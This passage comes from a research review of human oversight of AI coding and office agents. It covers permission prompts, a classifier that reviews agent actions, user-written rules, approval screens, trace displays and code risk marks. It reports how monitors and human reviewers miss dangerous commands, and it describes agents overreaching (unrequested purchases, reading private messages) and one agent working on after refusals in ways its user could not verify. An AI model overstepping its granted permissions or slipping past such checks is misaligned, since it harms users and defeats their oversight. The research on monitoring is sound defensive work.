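These figures are better evidence against the prompts than the 97% is, because people had to take a deliberate step to avoid the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said in an interview that the agent was supposed to save time, but "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some of the people who turned prompts off may have been running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic offers one, but maintaining it takes work because users must configure each new capability.

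People also seem to move away from approving each step as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

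That may be right, but the interruption figures are weak evidence of greater vigilance. An agent that runs without prompts can work longer in each turn, which leaves more time for something to go wrong and for the user to notice. A new user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the displayed text changed.

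Anthropic then compared the testers with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. On the same commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

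| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, the share blocked would have been

(137 + 800 + 6) ÷ 1,053 = 89.6%

The total is 13.6% with the person's decision alone, 89.0% with the classifier's alone, and 89.6% with both, so adding the person to the classifier raises the total by about half a percentage point.

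People were also less likely to block the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only 5.2% of the commands it allowed (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If people's decisions had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116, and a shortfall this large is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ .005). Some commands were probably harder than others for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

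Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation would produce this decline, but the decline is the smaller part of the problem. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing them fewer prompts would not have been enough to make them good reviewers. The decline may also have another cause. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the moment of the swap was random, and if it wasn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

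Anthropic designed and paid for the study, and had a commercial interest in showing that automatic review works. The testers weren't working on their own code, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own database. But even if they caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

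The choice of commands is a more serious limitation. The commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognise them from the text. Many real cases depend on whether the user has agreed to an action, which the user knows better than a hired tester does.

The announcement also gives no false rejection rate for the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The best available substitute comes from Anthropic's March account, in which an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and apply both rates to 10,000 actions:

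dangerous actions blocked = 10 × 0.89 ≈ 9

harmless actions blocked = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

About four in five blocks would be false alarms, but a block usually doesn't stop the work because Claude finds another way to continue.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

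This evidence comes from real projects, where users did have a stake, and the gap persisted at every level of severity. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits or tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so auto mode would look safer than it was if the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily. Finally, a model graded the sessions, and the result would be affected if it judged one kind more leniently.

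### Automatic review as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to its current documentation, auto mode is the default on every plan for sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, with exceptions such as organisations with special settings for health data.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written, except those broad enough to allow arbitrary code. It allows most file reads and most edits in the working directory. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk the classifier into a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason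 and looks for a safer approach.

How auto mode handles edits matters most to a person reviewing code. Most edits go straight into the files without the classifier or the developer checking them, and people review them later in a diff. The classifier looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, so a function that ignores refunds would pass through as easily as a correct one. Anthropic reports that users at companies that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Keen users may have adopted it first, but if auto mode caused the increase, it also gave reviewers more code to read.

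The March account shows how Anthropic weighed wrongly blocking ordinary actions against missing dangerous ones. The classifier made a quick yes-or-no check, then a second, slower check that reasoned about anything the first had flagged. The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. Adding the second cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

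The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also can't be used to judge whether people would have done better, because Anthropic collected some of the 52 from sessions in which an employee had caught and refused the action.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier would take this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites an independent test, AmPermBench, which similarly found that when requests were deliberately ambiguous, automatic review missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission.

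Under the current rules, a user can tell Claude in the conversation to go ahead after a block, but the message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. The approval normally covers one action. Writing such a message takes more thought than pressing a button, and is difficult without knowing what the command will affect. But users can also approve a blocked action from a list of recent blocks, which again requires only a button press.

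Auto mode also pauses when the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, according to Anthropic's documentation. These prompts are rarer than the old ones and come after repeated blocks, so users may pay more attention to them. But work has stopped by then, and approving is the quickest way to restart it.

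Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although people in one experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people review a few important commands instead of clicking through a long series of prompts. A developer can stay in auto mode and write an "ask" rule for deployment commands alone, so that a prompt appears only a few times a week. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

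Other companies have made similar changes. In their announcement of Auto-review, a feature of the code editor Cursor, Gomes and McPeak argue that prompting people too often creates its own safety problem, because they stop reading the prompts carefully.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

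The remaining risk depends on how much people use the agent. In the experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116, nearly eight times fewer. If automatic review led developers to run so many more agents that dangerous attempts rose eightfold, the benefit would disappear. Such growth is possible, since Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Longer uninterrupted work does not necessarily mean more dangerous attempts. Limiting what the agent can access reduces the damage however many attempts it makes.

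### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed before the data came in. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, calendar work and a trip to the airport, with no coding tasks.

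The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, an automatic reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

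| | Approved every action | Automatic reviewer | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rules group and the automatic reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Late in recruitment, Yan added people to the rules group without randomly assigning them. Excluding them made both gaps slightly larger.

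The rules did little because most of them settled nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant wanted to act. The rules group faced 245 attempts at overreach in total:

| Rule that applied | Attempts | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Never | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |

People therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. When a rule decided the outcome, it blocked 31 of 46 attempts (67%), a higher rate than any group achieved overall. But 20 of those 31 blocks came from ten people who had ruled out all access to private information, a category in which every attempt happened to be overreach. A "never" rule for spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted.

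People who wrote rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that had to approve or reject every action, and it isn't clear why. Selection explains part of the gap, because anyone who chose "never" didn't get a prompt. But 60.4% of all overreach in the rules group went ahead, counting the attempts that the rules decided, so selection can't explain the whole result. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment couldn't test that, and participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

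"Overreach" here means going beyond the assigned task, which isn't always unwelcome. In the group that approved everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Some of the other approvals may also have been sensible.

The automatic reviewer's setup was also weaker than Claude Code's. It sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, who approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the tasks required.

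Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen any prompts and mostly chose to keep deciding case by case. Developers using Claude Code often wrote theirs to get rid of prompts they were tired of, and many chose rules that allowed almost anything. Few rules in either group usefully specified in advance which actions to allow. Such rules are hard to write for a coding tool because they match the text of a command, and two commands that look alike can have very different effects.

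Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in what people approve. For example, if someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the assistant could propose a rule for that recipient and ask the user to confirm it. But Salerno and colleagues note that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or a deadline, so they aren't good evidence of what someone wants. Asking for confirmation helps only if people read that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

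### How developers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to describe themselves favourably.

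Few of them treated all requests alike. Most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act as the system administrator.

If people follow these habits, they could approve 97% of prompts and still examine the few that matter. The experiment with paid testers suggests that people often fail to examine those few, at least in unfamiliar projects. A developer who relies on dangerous requests looking unusual has to notice the difference, which becomes harder when similar prompts keep arriving.

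Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about code review and permissions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users. The difference was not statistically significant, so careful code review was a poor guide to whether users closely reviewed the actions they approved.

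The problem may be less serious than the 61% suggests, because the survey listed seven types of action and counted any developer who often approved even one of them without close review. For individual types, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be reasonable. The researchers didn't ask which actions people had already allowed through rules, so respondents may have been describing different sets of prompts.

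Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas with a permission prompt they have to predict the effects of a command that hasn't run. It's also possible that people who read diffs are more careful in general.

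Developers who knew about the risks didn't seem to review actions more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. Awareness is unlikely to make people careless. Heavier users may hear about more problems and also see more prompts, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning developers about agents will make them read the prompts.

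Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither recruited a random sample of developers. Wu and colleagues also discarded about two-thirds of their 583 submissions as incomplete, ineligible, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable, and may have removed some genuine answers.

Even a careful refusal may not achieve what the developer intended. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Claude Code's auto mode partly does this, since a user can write "don't push" and the classifier will block every matching action until the user lifts the ban. But the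 ban is lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation, so Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a "deny" rule.

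## What the approval screen shows: evidence, traces and risk marks

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, covers 15 systems, most of which ask the user about one command or call at a time. A single command can look harmless even when an earlier step has made it dangerous. For example, if a coding agent copies a password into a settings file and, ten steps later, asks to push its work to the team's usual repository, the developer sees a routine push. A screen with more information could reveal the problem, but it would take longer to read, and the developer might still misjudge it.

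### Four screens for the same request

In November 2026, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues reported an experiment on this problem in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The experiment used office work (email, shared documents and purchasing) instead of code. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, but sending this file would break the user's restriction to summary totals.

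The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- **Short request:** a brief description of the action.
- **Exact arguments:** the description, plus the precise details the agent would pass to the tool.
- **Full log:** all of that, plus the user's original restriction and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order.
- **Consequence screen:** the same facts as the full log, organised around what the action would do.

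The consequence screen quotes the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, a short statement connects the request to the earlier steps. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The screen highlights the log entries that support the statement, and the reviewer can open them. It doesn't state whether the action breaks the restriction.

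Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe, meaning that they broke the user's restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
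| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence screen | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

False acceptance fell by more than half between the first screen and the last, a drop of 30.8 percentage points. Giving people more information accounted for 22.5 of those points. They also understood the requests better, answering 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the short request and 76.7% with the full log. But with the log they took more than twice as long over each decision and found the work much more demanding.

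The effect of organising the same facts differently is much less certain. After adjusting for the type and length of the task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced false acceptance by 7.9 points compared with the full log. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the new arrangement may have made no difference. People were about five seconds faster with it, but the interval for that difference only just excluded zero. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and don't report assigning people to the screens at random.

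The consequence screen also gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, although these requests were among those that most needed explaining. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each screen. Thirty decisions per screen are too few for a firm conclusion, but a single statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

In the experiment, the consequence statements were always correct. A real product would have to produce them automatically, so the researchers built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores the agent's description of them. When the agent creates a file, the monitor counts it as derived from everything the agent read to make it. This rule is deliberately cautious, so even a file of totals counts as derived from the raw rows behind them. The monitor then checks the result against the user's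 restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 good requests. It gave no verdict on another eight cases. With some records missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the records were complete. The consequence statement would not warn a reviewer about a violation the monitor had missed.

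A monitor that can describe a violation can also block it without human approval. When the researchers had the monitor block violations, one of their two test agents carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. People using the consequence screen refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests and 17 of 120 good ones, though their cases were different from those in the agent runs. The researchers suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending people the cases the monitor can't decide, with a note of what evidence is missing.

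### If one request in a hundred is unsafe

An agent in ordinary use would rarely make unsafe requests half the time. Suppose that it makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are unsafe. If people made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, the consequence screen would give

unsafe requests approved = 10 × 0.242 ≈ 2.4

good requests refused = 990 × 0.142 ≈ 141

time = 1,000 × 33.2 seconds ≈ 9.2 hours

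The same calculation for all four screens gives:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests refused | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 5.5 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact arguments | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Full log | 3.3 | 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Consequence screen | 2.4 | 141 | 9.2 hours |

The times are probably too low because they are based on the median decision time instead of the average, and a few very slow decisions would raise the average above the median.

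Replacing the short request with the consequence screen would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also add nearly five hours of reviewing and lead people to refuse 59 more good requests. That is about 19 good requests refused and an hour and a half of reviewing for each extra unsafe action stopped. A company might accept this to prevent a leak of customer records, but probably not to prevent a badly named file.

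Overall accuracy, like the acceptance rate, depends on the share of requests that are unsafe. In the experiment, people made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the consequence screen and 68.3% with the short request. If only 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe, the figures would be about 86% with the consequence screen and 91% with the short request. The consequence screen is more accurate only when more than about 16% of requests are unsafe. Accuracy also gives a leaked file and a needless refusal equal weight.

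The estimate of 59 extra refusals is much less reliable than the estimate for unsafe actions because it comes from a difference of seven approvals (110 versus 103), which could easily be due to chance.

The error rates might change if unsafe requests were rare. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay suspicious. If people saw hundreds of harmless requests, they would probably become habituated and approve more requests, both safe and unsafe. Most of Anthropic's testers, who each saw only one dangerous command, approved it, although the tasks and people were also different.

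Finding out would take a lot of reviewing time. Hossain and colleagues collected 120 decisions on unsafe requests for each screen. If 1% of requests were unsafe, researchers would need 12,000 decisions per screen to collect that many. For the consequence screen alone, that would take more than 110 hours.

### Finding errors faster without accepting fewer

A reviewer can also check an agent's finished work using a trace, a record of the steps the agent took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, describes three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The tasks involved finding information or using websites, not reviewing code changes.

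The first study tested the existing display, which listed each step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

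The second study tested three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Each display was used for different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People took longest with the specification.

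People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because it can show that the agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order but leave out the price it misread on one of them.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper gives percentages and average ratings, from which the counts follow:

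| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't reduce false acceptances. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer correct answers, and a difference of two could easily be chance. But people who accepted wrong answers were more confident about them.

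The small samples also leave doubt about the speed and confidence results. The 95% interval for the time saved when people caught an error included a slight slowdown, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excluded zero.

The green ticks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues used recorded actions instead of the agent's account, but a reviewer could still put too much trust in a monitor's confident statement when it was wrong. They recommend testing this by giving reviewers deliberately wrong statements.

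A November 2026 experiment with traces from coding agents had more encouraging results. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) present VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about parts of real runs, using VibeTrace for five questions and the ordinary text log of OpenCode, a coding agent, for the other five. With VibeTrace they got 95% right and took 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log.

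These questions were about what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it, and none were about whether to accept the agent's code. A reviewer who understands every step of a run can still accept a silent defect, such as billing code that ignores refunds, because no step fails or turns red.

Instead of simply accepting or rejecting a change, a VibeTrace user can go back to an earlier step, add an instruction and let the agent continue from there, keeping the work done before that step. Four people in the first Magentic-UI study had asked for something similar. In one case, a VibeTrace user returned to the point before the agent had started building an application and told it to settle the design first. The agent then asked about the design, which it hadn't done the first time.

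### Risk marks for changes to many files

A diff gives every changed line the same prominence, even when one line controls payments and another changes a label. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool that researchers at JetBrains and Lund University designed with developers to direct attention to the riskier parts of a change.

Seventeen practitioners attended the first workshop and wrote down 64 difficulties with reviewing AI-written changes. They then voted on which groups of difficulties were dangerous, and 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust. The researchers concluded that reviewers' main problem was deciding how much care each part of a change needed. Seven of the practitioners returned to sketch a tool, which has three levels:

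1. **Overview:** The reviewer sees the whole change in diagrams of the program's structure or the flow of data, or reads an explanation of it. Another view shows how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, the agent spent on each part.
2. **File analysis:** The tool takes the reviewer through the files one at a time and points out risks and possible faults.
3. **Code snippet review:** The reviewer examines small groups of related edits.

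Seven design ideas, which the researchers call constructs, support these levels:

| Construct | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Zooming in and out | Moves the reviewer between the three levels |
| Walk-through | Explains the change and the reasons for it |
| Risk per file | Estimates how serious the effects of changing a file could be |
| Risk per line | Does the same for individual lines |
| Judge | Uses an AI to look for faults and marks its findings red, yellow or green |
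| Security cage | Limits what the agent can do and shows the reviewer those limits |
| Chunk | Groups the smallest set of edits that a team can apply without breaking the build or the tests |

The developers proposed estimating risk from the project's history. A file or line that people have rarely changed would count as high risk, and one they change often as low risk. This is easy to calculate, but code can stay the same for years either because it is vital or because nobody uses it, and a new file has no history to base an estimate on.

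Another common measure could rank the same files in the opposite order. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) describes earlier research that used the number of past bug fixes in a file as a sign of risk. A file with 20 past fixes would be high risk by that measure, but low risk by the developers' measure because it changes often. A reviewer who sees only a red mark can't tell which measure it's based on.

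An approval screen could sort files by estimated risk as well as mark them. *Does Order Matter?* reports that files near the beginning of a change tend to get more attention than later ones. Putting the riskiest files first could therefore help even if the reviewer ignored the marks. However, a faulty file wrongly rated as low risk would move further down the list.

According to Adams and colleagues, the risk score behind Meta's RADAR supports about 20 features, including rules for what engineers can merge during a code freeze, when a team restricts changes. A misleading score could leave a change unread in Meta's system, while in JetBrains's design it might send a reviewer to the wrong file.

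The AI judge has a similar weakness, because its verdict is also AI output and may be wrong. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge this and want the tool to present the verdict as a probability. A green light would be poor evidence if the judge were no better than the models Cuadron and Gupta tested, which barely beat chance.

Chunks are a more concrete improvement because they split up a complex change with less risk of showing only half a repair, which B-Assist could do. A chunk would keep the two halves together if the code couldn't compile or pass its tests without both. But if the code passed every test with only half the repair, the tool might separate the halves.

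The evidence for the design consists of opinions from an online survey, in which the researchers showed an animation of a partly interactive prototype they had built with prepared AI output. They received 97 responses and discarded 54 that appeared to be AI-generated, leaving 43. On a five-point scale, respondents gave the overview an average of 3.50, file analysis 3.69 and code snippet review 3.91. Sixty-three per cent expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort, and 52% expected to need less effort to judge whether code was trustworthy.

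About a third of the respondents had attended one of the earlier workshops, so some were rating ideas they had helped to develop. Nobody used the tool to review a change, so the survey couldn't show whether risk marks help people find defects. The expected saving in effort might come from reading less of the code, which would be useful only if the marks were in the right places. Several respondents thought the security cage was unclear or unnecessary, and five wanted to move freely between views instead of following three levels.

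A warning that doesn't help resolve the reviewer's doubts could also lead to more false rejections. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners what they do when they are still uncertain about a pull request. For AI-written code, 43.9% would block the request until the uncertainty was resolved, compared with 19.4% for human-written code. Fewer would ask for specific evidence about AI-written code (28.7%) than about human-written code (44.7%). These are stated intentions, but they suggest that a red mark needs to come with something the reviewer can check.

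### Highlighting uncertain code

Researchers had tried marking individual pieces of AI-written code several years earlier. A language model writes code one token at a time and gives each possible token a probability, so an obvious approach is to highlight the tokens with low probabilities.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this approach with two others. Thirty programmers each corrected three pieces of faulty AI-written code, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a low generation probability, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

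| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit. A model can give a low probability to a variable's name because many names would work, and it can give a high probability to code that is wrong. In one task, the highlights did not mark an incorrect function name but did mark `def`, the keyword that starts a function in Python.

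People worked significantly faster with the highlights based on likely edits than with the highlights based on probability. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant. The differences in test results weren't significant either (p = .145), although a study of 30 people could have missed a useful improvement.

The likely-edit highlights also had an advantage that a real tool would lack. The researchers had asked six other programmers to correct each piece of code, then marked the tokens that at least four of them had changed, so the marks were close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues intended this as a test of the idea, and suggested that companies could train a general version on records of programmers' edits.

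Even an accurate mark could make people think they had finished fixing the code when they hadn't. One program converted numbers to base 7 and added an unwanted zero to every result. The only highlight was on that zero. Deleting it made the code pass every test the participants had, but the code still failed in one case the tests didn't cover.

HiLDe, a later coding assistant by Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), added explanations and alternatives. A second model estimates where a different token would make an important difference to the program, and HiLDe highlights only a handful of these decisions. A programmer can open a highlighted token to see the coding model's other options, with a short explanation of each. For example, if the code stores a password using a weak method, the list might include a stronger one.

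Eighteen people, nearly all students, completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. Their code had an average of 2.67 security vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 without it, a reduction of 31%. They also took longer to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, an average of 76.2 seconds compared with 35.6. They spent some of that time reading the alternatives, so the result doesn't show that a delay alone would make code safer.

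The list of alternatives may also have limited what people looked for. In a task that involved opening files from a protected folder, many HiLDe users chose an option that blocked one way out of the folder, but none used the function that would have blocked another. The researchers chose tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code, so the experiment couldn't show how often HiLDe would lead people to change code that was already safe.

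*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) also addresses which lines and tokens to mark. It aims to produce calibrated confidence scores, so that about 80% of the lines with a score of 80% are correct. Calibrated scores would make the marks more trustworthy on average, but a reviewer would still need a way to check whether a particular line was wrong.

### Watching the code run

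A reviewer can learn more about a line of code by running it. Live programming shows a program's values beside the code and updates them as someone edits. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues ran an early test of this with AI-written code, reported in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023). They gave 17 people an editor with AI suggestions. Eight of them saw live values, while the other nine could run the code with a button but had to add print statements to see the values inside it.

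In one task, the code had to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five AI suggestions were wrong. Three people without live values submitted faulty code that they believed was correct. One of them had relied partly on an incorrect comment in the code that it handled ties alphabetically. None of the eight people with live values made this mistake, and five of them found the problem by noticing that several pairs had the same count.

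In the other task, a calculation on a table of data, two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without live values ran out of time before they could work out which ones to trust, but nobody with live values did. All six failures across the two tasks were among people without live values, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for either task (p = .206 for both).

One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five of the nine people without live values. None of the eight people with live values failed. Comparing people instead of tasks gives a p-value of about .03, which is suggestive but weaker than it looks because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. Live values didn't make people significantly faster or more confident, but they did make the table task feel less demanding, probably because people no longer had to write print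 statements and rerun the code for each suggestion.

Many people who use AI to write code already check it by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified scientists' descriptions of how they had checked AI-written code. In 52.8% of the descriptions, they ran the code and looked for errors. They read the code in 19.4% and used a set of tests in only 2.8%. Code with a silent defect can run without errors, so live values would give these users more to examine than whether the program finishes.

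Live values reveal a fault only if the input triggers it. The text in the letter-pair task contained a tie, so the fault was visible on the screen. With a text that had no tie, every value could have been right even though the code was wrong. Ferdowsi and colleagues also used short, self-contained programs. A change across ten files may need a database or another service before it can run, and it could produce far more live values than a reviewer would read.

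## Pull requests written by agents on GitHub

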